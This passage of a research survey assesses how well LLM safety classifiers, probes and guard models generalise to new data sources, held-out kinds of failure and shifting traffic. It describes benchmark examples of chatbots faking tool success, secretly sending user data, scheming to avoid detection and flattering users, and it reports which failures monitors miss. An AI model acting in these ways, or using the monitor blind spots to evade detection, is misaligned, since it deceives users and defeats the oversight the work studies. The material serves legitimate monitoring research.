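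Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 50%. Among the 50 most important features for Llama-3.1-8B, 14 (28%) were shortcuts, and the share reached 44% on another model. Eight of the 14, including features that respond to the layout of one dataset, were active about as often on benign prompts as on malicious ones. The other six were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts, so they looked like real signs of an attack until Fomin removed a particular dataset. Three datasets that contain only malicious prompts account for 11 of the 14.

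The 28% figure depends heavily on Fomin's cutoff and on the number of features counted. With a cutoff of 30% instead of 50%, 14% of the top 50 features are shortcuts, and with a cutoff of 70%, 56% are. Keeping the cutoff at 50% but counting the top 200 features gives 43%.

Low retention is also an imperfect sign of a shortcut. A feature that recognises attempts to steal a password would lose most of its weight without the password dataset, because it wouldn't help classify the other training data, but it would still detect a real attack. Conversely, if several datasets share the same misleading format, a feature for that format keeps its weight when any one of them is missing, so it counts as stable even though it is a shortcut.

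In the third step, Fomin set all the identified shortcut features to zero and repeated the LODO test. Average AUC on the six datasets with both classes went from 0.867 to 0.866. Results improved by 2.8 points on Deepset and worsened by 2.4 points on Jayavibhav. Fomin concludes that the analysis can identify which features are specific to a dataset but does not explain the gap.

Shortcuts may still be to blame despite this result. The datasets are so easy to recognise that other features probably carry the same information, and the classifier can use those instead. The analysis also used the autoencoder's features, whereas the fall from 0.996 to 0.912 was for a probe on raw activations. The experiment does rule out a simple repair in which a developer finds the bad features and deletes them.

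Finally, Fomin tried seven ways of reducing the gap. They changed the held-out score by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, which is small compared with gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points. Preliminary runs had used two methods for training across domains. Group DRO gives more weight to whichever group of training data the classifier is doing worst on, and DANN trains a representation that makes it hard to tell which domain an example came from. In these runs, accuracy rose by 13 points on BIPIA but fell by 9 on the password dataset, and such gains and losses offset each other in the average. The results also changed with the random seed.

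### One source, six sources or sixteen

Each of Fomin's LODO probes trained on 16 datasets that differed in topic, format and type of attack, but this variety did not close the gap. The results don't show how much variety helps, because Fomin never varied the number of datasets. A probe trained on two might have done far worse than one trained on 16, or nearly as well. To measure the effect, a researcher could train probes on 2, 4, 8 and 16 datasets, keep the total number of prompts and the share of malicious ones the same, and test each probe on the same unseen datasets.

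Fomin's datasets also varied in one unhelpful way, because eleven of the 17 had only one class and two others were more than 90% malicious. In theory, sources should have both harmful and harmless examples in the same format, and only four of the datasets come close to that. A second benchmark of balanced datasets might therefore give a smaller gap with the same number of sources, although Jayavibhav and Qualifire show that balance within a dataset doesn't guarantee a small gap.

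Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, ran a similar test on more uniform data. They used seven benchmarks of safe and unsafe prompts, including ToxicChat and BeaverTails, training on six at a time and holding out the seventh. Across nine models, the best single-layer probe had an average AUC of 0.941 on prompts from the same benchmarks as its training data and 0.842 on held-out benchmarks. This 10-point drop is about as large as Fomin's, even though these benchmarks contain no password games or agent tools. Two probes that combined information from every layer reached 0.889 on the held-out benchmarks, a gain of nearly 5 points, which is more than any of Fomin's fixes achieved. Making better use of the model's activations may therefore improve performance on unseen data more than rebalancing or reweighting the training set, at least on this kind of prompt.

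Guard models show the same pattern when they train on one source. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents LR-GUARD, which is built on Llama-3.1-8B. Its developers trained separate versions on WildGuardMix, ToxicChat and NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 safety dataset. The scores are F1 for classifying prompts, averaged over three runs.

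| Training data | Test on Aegis 2.0 | Test on WildGuardMix | Test on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

On every test set, the version trained on the same source beat the others by 6 to 15 points. The versions trained on other data did worst on ToxicChat's real messages, and the version trained on ToxicChat did worst on WildGuardMix, which contains many disguised requests. The ToxicChat version had far fewer training examples than the WildGuardMix version, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the kind of data from the effect of the amount. LR-GUARD's developers also did not train a version on two of the datasets and test it on the third. That test, with the total number of training examples held constant, would show whether a second source helps a guard model on a source it has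 never seen.

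## Tests that hold out a whole kind of failure

A LODO test measures how well a classifier works on a new source, but the classifier has often trained on similar harm. When Fomin held out HarmBench, for example, the probe had still trained on the harmful requests in AdvBench. A developer also needs to know how a classifier performs on kinds of misbehaviour that its training data doesn't cover, such as a chatbot lying about what it has just done. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) and used it to test whether training on other kinds of failure helps.

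### A deliberately narrow training set

Released guard models are poorly suited to this kind of test. Their developers trained them on very large safety datasets, so a researcher would first have to find several kinds of failure that none of those datasets covers. Developers would then probably add these failures to the training data for their next models, and the benchmark would soon be out of date.

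Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by training their own guard models on data that leaves out several well-known failures. Their training set has 85,164 labelled conversations. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, and the responses come from a language model that was told to show a certain level of harmful intent. A second model scored how harmful each response actually was, and the researchers used this score to label the conversation safe or unsafe. They fine-tuned six base models: Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion.

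The base models' pretraining data probably included text about flattery and insecure code. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little, because guard models learn mostly from later training which behaviour counts as unsafe. Commercial guard models train on many more kinds of failure, so their recall on the same tests could be much higher.

### The seven held-out failures

| Failure | What the chatbot does | Conversations |
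|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request that the user has disguised, for example with a cipher | 583 |
| Missing tools | Pretends to have a tool that it lacks, or claims that a failed tool call worked | 1,458 |
| Hidden tool use | Uses a tool for something the user didn't ask for and doesn't mention it | 1,488 |
| Insecure code | Writes code with a security flaw | 1,998 |
| Scheming | Plans in its visible reasoning to cause harm and avoid detection | 1,006 |
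| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user instead of answering truthfully | 2,203 |
| Controlling responses | Subtly steers the user towards harmful behaviour | 1,499 |

In one missing-tools conversation, the chatbot tries to create a gym playlist, gets an error message, and congratulates the user on the new playlist. In a case of hidden tool use, a user asks whether 17 is prime. The chatbot emails the user's conversation log and profile data to someone, then answers the question correctly.

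The test sets for scheming, sycophancy and controlling responses use ordinary HH-RLHF prompts, so only the responses are unusual. In the other four test sets, the prompts also differ from those in the training data.

To check that the training data lacked these failures, Feng and colleagues wrote rules for each one and had a language model apply them to samples of training and test conversations. Between 92.8% and 100% of the test conversations matched the rules for the failure they were meant to show. In the guard models' training data, the match rate was between 0.3% and 2.9% for six of the failures, but 7.8% for controlling responses. The test and training conversations also overlapped heavily in length and reading level, so a classifier couldn't easily use either to tell them apart.

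Feng and colleagues attribute most of the matches in the training data to mistakes by the judge. However, the mistakes they show are all test conversations that the judge wrongly rejected, so they aren't evidence of how often it wrongly accepted training conversations. If 7.8% is right, about 6,600 training conversations contain controlling responses. The guard models also catch controlling responses more often than any other failure, and leakage could explain part of that success.

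### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

Feng and colleagues test monitors that consist of a guard model alone or combined with another detector. For each monitor, they choose a threshold that flags 1% of the 2,160 safe in-distribution test conversations, which is about 22 false alarms. They then measure the share of examples of each failure that score above the threshold.

The guard model built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations from the same distribution as its training data. On the kinds of failure held out of training, its recall ranged from 82.7% for controlling responses to 0.0% for insecure code. Feng and colleagues report an average recall of 38.8%, but that figure includes the in-distribution test. The average over the seven held-out kinds is 31.3%.

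The same model caught 0.6% of the missing-tools conversations and 2.8% of those with hidden tool use. Feng and colleagues explain that function calls in the training data always succeed and are labeled safe, so the guard model learned to treat function calls as safe. The documentation for MOOD Bench, the software that runs the benchmark, also lists function-calling conversations among the safe ones used to set thresholds.

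Larger models did somewhat better on average, but none of the six guard models caught any insecure code.

### Adding other failures to the training data

Feng and colleagues then used the test sets as extra training data. They first added examples of one failure at a time to the original training set and tested each resulting guard model on the other six.

With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, adding hidden tool use raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. Adding jailbreaks raised recall on scheming from 37.1% to 57.5% and on hidden tool use from 2.8% to 20.8%. But recall fell in 12 of the 42 combinations. For example, adding insecure code lowered recall on scheming to 30.7%.

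These gains may only reflect similarity between two failures. Feng and colleagues chose the seven failures to differ from the training set, not from each other, and both tool failures, for example, involve function calls. To separate the effect of similarity from that of diversity, they compared two further results for each held-out failure.

The first is the "union" of six guard models, each trained on the original data plus one of the other failures. The union flags a conversation if any of the six models does. The second is the "all-but-one" model, a single model trained on the original data plus all six other failures.

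Suppose the held-out failure is sycophancy, which may resemble controlling responses. Both the all-but-one model and one model in the union were trained on controlling responses, so both benefit from any resemblance. If the all-but-one model catches clearly more sycophancy, it must have learned something from the combination of failures that no model learned from a single failure. Feng and colleagues attribute this difference to diversity itself.

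The table shows recall for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, with the difference in percentage points.

| Held-out failure | Original training set | Union | All-but-one | All-but-one minus union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% | −7.4 |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% | +2.3 |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% | +17.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% | +1.5 |
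| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% | +23.2 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% | −0.6 |
| Controlling responses | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% | −2.2 |

Training on the failures together clearly helped only with scheming and hidden tool use. For scheming, the benefit ranged from 5 to 34 points across all six base models. For hidden tool use, it was 15 to 17 points with the three Gemma models, but the Qwen models showed almost no benefit or a small loss. On controlling responses, the all-but-one model did worse than the union with every base model. Across all base models and failures, the all-but-one model did better than the union in 19 of 42 comparisons. Feng and colleagues conclude that diversity helps with some failures but that developers shouldn't rely on it alone.

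A developer deciding whether to collect more kinds of failure would compare the all-but-one model with the original guard model, rather than with the union. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, recall rose on all seven failures, and average recall rose from 31.3% to 51.8%. For the other five base models, average recall rose by 11 to 17 percentage points. Some of this gain comes from similarity between failures, but a developer benefits from that too, because training data that covers more kinds of failure is more likely to include something that resembles a new one.

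Insecure code is the exception. The models trained on the other six kinds of failure caught only 0% to 10% of it.

### Problems with the comparison

The union has an unfair advantage because each of its six models has its own 1% false positive rate. The union's false positive rate could be anywhere from 1%, if the models all wrongly flag the same safe conversations, to 6%, if they each flag different ones. It is probably closer to 1%, since the six models share most of their training data. Feng and colleagues also found that five guard models trained on identical data gave highly correlated scores. But they don't report the union's false positive rate, and neither the main results nor the appendix corrects for it.

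Even a small difference in false positive rate could affect the comparison. When Feng and colleagues doubled the allowed rate from 1% to 2%, average recall for the original Gemma guard model rose from 38.8% to 44.1%. If the union's true rate is 2%, its looser threshold may therefore account for about 5 points of its recall. Without those points, the union would fall slightly behind on sycophancy and controlling responses, where it now leads slightly, and diverse training data would look more useful than Feng and colleagues conclude. Setting stricter thresholds, so that the six models together flag 1% of safe conversations, would make the comparison fair.

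A second problem could make diversity look more useful than it is. Feng and colleagues describe adding only the unsafe test sets to the training data, without safe conversations in the same formats. A guard model trained on six kinds of strange conversation, all unsafe, could learn to flag anything unlike ordinary chat. It would then catch many unfamiliar failures, and its benchmark score would hardly suffer for flagging unusual safe conversations, because the threshold depends only on familiar safe ones.

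The large gain on scheming could come partly from the layout of the conversations. Every scheming conversation shows the chatbot's private reasoning before its reply, an unusual layout that a classifier could notice without understanding the plan. The researchers could check this by testing the all-but-one models on harmless conversations, some with visible reasoning, some with secure code, and some with honest reports of failed function calls.

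The amount of training data also differs. Each model in the union trained on between 583 and 2,203 additional unsafe conversations, while the all-but-one models trained on more than 8,000. Giving every model the same number of added conversations would show whether detection of scheming and hidden tool use improved because of the variety of the data or the quantity.

### A similar test with paired safe examples

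Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, also trained a classifier on some kinds of misbehaviour and tested it on others. Their benchmark pairs each example of misbehaviour with a harmless response to the same request, so it measures false alarms on the same kind of task. It has 3,010 items in three categories:

- Safety and permission violations include answers to harmful requests and insecure code.
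- Sycophancy and bias covers cases where a hint in the prompt leads a model to a wrong answer. The researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly without the hint.
- Specification gaming means exploiting a loophole to appear successful without doing the task, for example by inventing citations.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on different parts of a separate training set. After training on safety violations in code, it caught all such violations, up from 41%, with a false positive rate of 3%. But it caught only 14% of specification gaming in code.

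Training on sycophancy in question answering had the opposite effect. The model caught most misbehaviour in almost every category, but it wrongly flagged between 64% and 93% of harmless responses. A test like MOOD could have missed this problem if the false alarms occurred only in unfamiliar formats.

Training on the full set of 153,581 examples, which added data from more categories, reduced false alarms overall and improved the detection of safety violations. However, it lowered recall on unseen specification gaming from 51% before fine-tuning to 30%. An 8-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern.

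Yang and colleagues don't compare the models at the same false positive rate, so recall may have fallen partly because the fine-tuned model flags less overall.

Holding out a topic may be an easier test than holding out a kind of behaviour, because requests for help with different crimes have much in common with each other but little with a false claim about a playlist. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports that a small prompt classifier remained robust on risk categories absent from its training data.

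*ProGuard* (2025) removes half the categories from a list of harms and tests whether guard models can recognise when unsafe content falls outside the shortened list. Most models struggle with this. But shortening the list doesn't change what the models were trained on, so the test can't show whether more varied training data would help.

### Detectors of unfamiliar input

Feng and colleagues propose pairing a guard model with a detector that measures how much a conversation differs from the training data. A conversation can then trigger an alarm because it looks harmful or because it looks unfamiliar. They tested several detectors, and two helped most.

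The first measures perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on the safe training conversations and averaged its perplexity over all the tokens in a new conversation. This works well for sycophancy, because the flattery makes many tokens hard to predict, but badly for the tool failures, because a few strange tokens barely change the average.

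The second uses the guard model's activations at the last token of a conversation. If a is the list of activations, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of such lists for safe training conversations, the Mahalanobis distance is

distance = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

The distance grows as *a* moves away from the average safe conversation, and grows fastest in directions where safe conversations vary little.

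To combine the detector with the guard model, Feng and colleagues add a multiple of its score:

combined score = guard score + λ × detector score

They choose the largest λ that doesn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations at a 1% false positive rate, so the choice doesn't depend on the held-out failures.

MOOD also includes 500 harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili, which test whether a detector raises false alarms on unfamiliar but safe text. The recall figures below are the published averages for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, and these averages include the in-distribution test.

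| Monitor | Average recall | Swahili conversations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis distance and 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

On the seven held-out failures alone, using both detectors raised average recall from 31.3% to 39.2%, but they helped little with the failures that the guard model missed most often. The Mahalanobis version caught 1.8% of insecure code and flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili, so unfamiliarity, as this detector measures it, is a poor sign of harm. The guard model raised no false alarms in Swahili, but this isn't necessarily a strength, because MOOD has no unsafe Swahili conversations and a guard model that never flagged Swahili would get the same result.

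*Trust The Typical* (2026) goes further than Feng and colleagues by treating safety as a matter of how typical a text is. Its detector learns only from examples of safe use. The paper argues that jailbreaks and similar attacks must deviate from natural language, so they are out-of-distribution by definition. This argument fits jailbreaks in cipher better than subtle bad advice in response to an ordinary question.

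*Position*, a critique of methods for detecting unfamiliar input, objects to detectors built on a classifier's features. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs, for instance, may confidently misclassify an aeroplane because it never had to learn features that identify one. A guard model's features could likewise leave out whatever makes a new failure unusual. Feng and colleagues nevertheless got higher average recall with activations from the trained guard model (44.8%) than with those from the base model (39.4%). The objection may still explain why the detector misses nearly all insecure code.

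More varied training data raised recall further than these detectors did. The next table gives average recall on the seven held-out failures, using the best combination of guard model and detectors for each base model.

| Base model | Original guard model | With the best detectors | All-but-one guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4% | 27.4% | 36.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3% | 39.2% | 51.8% |
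| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5% | 29.9% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0% | 31.7% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5% | 37.1% | 41.9% |

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the detectors, which needed no examples of the other failures. The all-but-one models may also raise many false alarms on unfamiliar safe text, and Feng and colleagues don't report how these models perform on the Swahili conversations. A developer could use both methods, but the researchers didn't test detectors combined with the guard models trained on more diverse data. The May 2026 version of the public MOOD Bench leaderboard lists only the methods from the original study, so it offers no independent results.

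The detectors themselves benefited from more varied data. Adding just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the examples that define "familiar" cut false alarms in Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average recall stayed at 44.8%. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can easily correct false alarms once they have checked that the conversations are harmless. But the added examples were in the same language as the test, so the result doesn't show whether they would reduce false alarms in Zulu or on harmless computer code. If they don't, a developer would need new examples for each kind of harmless text users send.

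## Evidence from real use and from change over time

A benchmark measures a classifier once, on text collected beforehand. Tracking a classifier over months can show how fast its error rates rise as users change what they write, and whether training on newer data lowers them again. This requires dated conversations with correct labels. AI companies have the conversations, but they keep them private and publish very little about how their classifiers perform on them.

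### Nine months after training

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied how a jailbreak detector's performance changes over time, without using a company's traffic. They assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023, fine-tuned a small Llama model on the first month of data, and tested it on the rest. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the model missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

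They then retrained the detector every week on all the prompts so far, using either correct labels or the detector's own labels. Each week's detector classified the next week's prompts.

| Detector | Attacks missed at 0.1% false positives | Attacks missed at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Retrained weekly, correct labels | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Retrained weekly, its own labels | 0.3% | 0.2% |

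The figures for the first detector are uncertain by about 2 points, but retraining clearly helped, and using correct labels brought no further improvement. The retrained detectors ended up with roughly ten times as much training data, so some of the gain may come from the amount of data rather than its recency.

### Retraining on a detector's own labels

Self-labelling, in which a detector retrains on its own labels, works when attacks change gradually. Suppose a detector flags anything that scores above 0.5, and somebody rewords a known attack. The new version scores 0.8, so the detector labels it an attack and trains on it. A further rewording that would have scored 0.4 before may now score 0.7. But a new kind of attack might score only 0.1, in which case the detector labels it safe and retraining on that label makes the mistake worse.

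Piet and colleagues tested this with two kinds of computer-generated attack that don't occur in their dataset. Among the prompts that drew a harmful response from a chatbot, the self-labelling detector caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. A second monitor swaps the harmful request in a suspicious prompt for ten others and checks whether the chatbot still complies. It caught 51% and 79%, but on the main dataset it missed 18.5% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

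Self-labelling can also fail when change is gradual. When the detector started from one week of data instead of a month, it missed 2.0% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate without retraining, 2.5% with weekly retraining on its own labels, and 0.2% with correct labels. A small classifier trained on top of a frozen Llama model, the closest thing in the study to a probe, missed 3.6% without retraining, 4.4% with its own labels, and 0.1% with correct ones. These are single runs, so the small losses from self-labelling could be chance. The gains from correct labels are much larger, which suggests that fresh text is reliably useful only if its labels are right.

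### Real prompts and simulated attacks

The benign prompts in JailbreaksOverTime are real messages from WildChat, but the timing of most attacks is simulated. About 3,000 attacks come from 76 templates on JailbreakChat, a website where visitors voted for jailbreaks that worked. For each day, the researchers drew ten templates using archived copies of the site. They weighted about half the draws by a template's total votes and half by how fast it was gaining votes. The other 900 attacks come from forums and prompt-sharing sites. Nearly all the attacks lacked a harmful request, so the researchers inserted a randomly chosen one from existing datasets.

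Each of the 76 templates therefore appears about 40 times on average. Later copies of a template already in the training data differ mainly in the inserted request, so they are easier to recognise than attacks that people keep rewriting. Some repetition is realistic because people share jailbreaks, but the votes only roughly indicate how often people used each template, and the success of self-labelling depends on how quickly the mix of attacks changes.

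The study draws the requests inserted into jailbreaks from the same pool throughout the ten months. A detector that recognises the request and ignores the jailbreak around it would lose little accuracy over time on this data, so the study may understate how much detectors degrade. The attacks and benign prompts also come from different sources, so a detector could tell them apart by features of the source, which would make all the error rates look too low.

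Attacks are also far more common in this dataset than in ordinary use. It has about 90 attacks and 450 benign prompts a week, so a false positive rate of 0.1% mislabels a benign prompt as an attack about once every two weeks. If a company screened a million conversations, of which 100 were attacks, the same rate would produce about 1,000 wrong labels. The detector would then retrain on ten times as many mislabelled benign conversations as real attacks. Piet and colleagues' results don't show whether self-labelling would still work under those conditions.

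### Noticing that a classifier has aged

Without correct labels, a developer may not notice that a classifier has got worse. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tests an alarm that needs no labels. It compares the classifier's most recent scores, for example the last 100, with a reference set from an earlier period:

D = the largest gap, over all scores s, between the share of recent scores up to s and the share of reference scores up to s

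If 90% of the reference scores are below 0.2 but only 50% of recent ones are, D is at least 0.4. The alarm goes off when D exceeds a threshold.

The alarm detected 86.8% of the changes in prompt streams that Leong constructed, taking about 40 prompts on average with a window of 100. But the reference prompts were benign and the new ones mostly harmful, so even a perfect classifier would have set it off. Leong therefore describes the test as detecting changes in scores, not losses of accuracy. False alarms were 5.4 times as common on mixed traffic, unless the alarm's threshold had been set using similar traffic. An alarm like this can help a developer decide when to label a new sample, but the developer still needs the labels to measure accuracy.

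### OpenAI's production traffic in 2022

OpenAI ran an early experiment on how useful new samples from real traffic are. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the company's moderation system and how the company chose user text for human labelling.

Random sampling wastes most of the labelling effort because harmful text is rare. In a random sample, 3.4% of texts fell into any harmful category and only 0.09% concerned self-harm. The researchers therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier helps to choose what humans label next:

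1. The classifier scores a large random sample of production text, about 500,000 items per round in their experiment.
2. The system selects about 2,000 of them. Some are random, some have high scores, and some have scores near 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.
3. Humans label the selection, and the classifier retrains with it.

About 40% of the texts chosen this way were harmful. After three rounds, the classifier had improved more in every category than one trained on random samples. Piet and colleagues also retrained their detector on the texts it was least certain about, but used the detector's own labels. When they kept only the most uncertain half of the data, the detector missed 2.2% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, up from 0.2% with all the data. Uncertain texts are valuable when a human labels them, but they are the ones a detector is most likely to mislabel.

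Markov and colleagues compared public, synthetic and production training data, testing every classifier on production traffic. They started with 90,000 public examples, then added 69,000 synthetic examples and finally 60,000 labelled production examples. They also trained a second version of each classifier with 100,000 unlabelled production texts, using a method that trains the classifier to represent public and production text in similar ways.

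Each score below is the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over eight harm categories. This area is large when a classifier finds most harmful text with few false alarms.

| Labelled training data | Labelled data only | With unlabelled production text |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Public and synthetic | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Public, synthetic and production | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The labelled production data raised the average by 0.25, more than three times as much as a slightly larger amount of synthetic data did. For self-harm, the score was 0.06 with public data, 0.09 with synthetic data and 0.62 with production data. Adding unlabelled production text to the public data raised the average by about 0.15, twice as much as adding the synthetic examples did. Adding the synthetic examples on top of the unlabelled text did not raise the average further.

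As in the ablations with natural data, the new data came from the same kind of source as the test. The experiment is strong evidence that a company should label its own traffic, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's traffic would help a classifier for another company's product. No version combined public and production data without the synthetic examples, so it is unknown how much synthetic data helps a classifier that already has production labels.

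The quality of the synthetic data mattered too. The 69,000 examples included pairs built from one template, such as an insult aimed at an ethnic group and the same words about a blanket. Adding them raised the score for hateful content from 0.42 to 0.55. In another test, the researchers generated twice as many examples as they had already labelled, and took each new label from the generator's instructions or examples. Adding these made the classifier worse.

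### Long inputs to Gemini

The format of prompts also changes in real use. Kramár and colleagues' probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set has only 3,175 prompts. Nearly all are short, and just 41 are multi-turn attacks. To test the probes on long prompts, Kramár and colleagues placed short requests in prompts full of computer code, up to about a million tokens long.

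| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averages all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention, short training prompts | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, long training prompts added | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Windowed attention, short training prompts | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but it missed most of the long attacks until the researchers added long prompts to its training data, which made training 22 times as expensive. The windowed probe scores ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest score, so harmless code elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute a harmful passage. Without any long training prompts, it did nearly as well as the attention probe trained on them, so for this shift a better design was a less expensive substitute for more varied data.

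Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation takes both a suitable design and training on diverse distributions. Their main results give limited support for the need for diversity, because they changed the training data only by adding long prompts. Besides fixing the failures on long attacks, this change meant the attention probe missed 29% of multi-turn attacks, down from 36%, and 36% of attacks disguised as stories, down from 43%. Misses on known jailbreaks rose slightly, from 2.4% to 3.3%. False positives on ordinary short prompts doubled from 0.3% to 0.6%, so the probe may have caught more attacks because it flagged more prompts overall.

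Google has since deployed probes informed by this work in Gemini products, but the paper gives no error rates from live use.

### What developers have published

Other developers report a few figures from live traffic, but they do not give recall on that traffic or compare classifiers trained on more and less varied data. Some of the figures in *Constitutional Classifiers++* come from a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores real conversations without blocking any. Between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, Anthropic's newest system flagged 0.05% of the traffic it screened.

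Anthropic set two earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. In production, one refused 0.073% of traffic and the other 0.038%. The rate on WildChat predicted the right order of magnitude but not the nearly twofold difference between the systems, although they may have screened different traffic.

A flag rate doesn't measure how many flags were correct or how much harm got through. Missed harm is hard to measure because, if one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, people would have to read about 100,000 random conversations to find a single example. Anthropic relies on red-teaming instead, which measures resistance to hired attackers, not recall on what users send. *Constitutional Classifiers++* suggests that training data closer to production traffic could improve the classifiers, but doesn't test this. It reports that a probe trained on about a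 quarter of the available data did no better with more.

An overall rate can also hide high error rates on a narrow topic. The first generation of these classifiers refused little user traffic overall, but *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a very difficult science benchmark, compared with 1.5% of those in the easier MMLU. Larger classifiers made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness, so the developers attribute these errors mainly to limited capability.

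A classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons shows how events can change the ordinary conversations a classifier sees. Anthropic built it with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and tested it on synthetic prompts, where it caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms. The test used just over 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic generated these prompts instead of using real conversations. The published accuracy of 96.2% implies that only about 80 were benign, so even a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of benign prompts could have raised no false alarms in this test.

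After deployment, events in the Middle East led more users to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier wrongly flagged some of these conversations. Anthropic corrected the errors with a second system that summarises and reviews flagged conversations in groups. Anthropic says the classifier still works well on real traffic but gives no error rates from deployment, so outsiders can't tell how common the wrong flags were.

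Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Safeguards Report* (2025) says the company will use real-world experience to improve its safeguards, but the public version omits proprietary and sensitive details. *SIRF* (2026), which describes an industrial content-moderation model, reports that the model kept its gains in precision over several months of use. It omits the traffic volumes, thresholds and confidence intervals needed to check whether the model's performance had declined.

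## Audits of the benchmarks

Because companies publish little about live traffic, most evidence about unseen data comes from public benchmarks. A benchmark score can be too high if the classifier trained on the test items or on data from the same sources, and too low if the benchmark defines harm differently from the classifier's policy. Both problems can distort comparisons of training sets, because a new source may overlap with one benchmark or use its definition of harm.

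### Overlap between training and test sets

Some developers have checked their own data for contamination. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) did so in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* for a small guard model trained on Russian and English. The training data overlapped with 21.3% of the prompts in Aegis 2.0, 10.0% of the attacks in the S-Eval benchmark, 3.2% of ToxicChat, and at least 27.1% of a Russian set of prompt injections.

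This overlap seems to have raised the scores very little. Removing the exact matches from Aegis 2.0 changed F1 from 0.8229 to 0.8230. The model missed only 4 of the 4,417 Russian injections, so even if all four were among the 73% with no known overlap, it caught 99.9% of that group. But near copies may remain, so these figures don't rule out a larger effect.

The same audit shows how translation can hide contamination. The Russian and English injection sets are translations of the same 4,417 items, but the search compared texts only within one language. It found little overlap with the English set, even though the training data contained many of the same items in Russian. A developer who translates a dataset into 16 languages could contaminate benchmarks in all of them without such a search detecting it.

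Searches for shared wording also produce false alarms. *Guarding with Judgment* found that 13-token sequences shared with answers in the WildGuardMix test set were stock refusals, which many chatbots word the same way. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) found no shared sequences of 10 or more tokens between its training data and two agent benchmarks, but that check would miss a paraphrased test item.

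*StepGuard* (2026) compares texts by meaning, then retrains its guard model without the examples whose tools closely resemble those in the benchmarks. Performance didn't fall systematically. Retraining is a better test than comparing similarity alone because it measures whether the overlap helped performance.

Two datasets can also share an origin without sharing many items. Choi and colleagues compared ExpGuard's dataset with three others and counted a prompt as overlapping if its similarity to some prompt in the other dataset exceeded 0.9, where 1 means identical. The overlap was 5.1% with WildGuardMix, 5.7% with SALAD-Bench and 18.6% with BeaverTails. The overlap with BeaverTails is higher because it and ExpGuard both draw on HH-RLHF. Roblox's *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* takes training prompts from WildGuardMix and measures generalization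 on that dataset's test set, which is an in-distribution test even if no prompt appears in both the training and test sets.

### Young's new prompts

If contamination inflated a classifier's scores, the classifier should do worse on unpublished prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on public prompts and on 145 new ones written for the study. The next table gives accuracy on both sets for the nine models for which Young lists both figures. It also gives recall estimates calculated from the published results, assuming that each model passed the new benign prompts as often as benign prompts in general.

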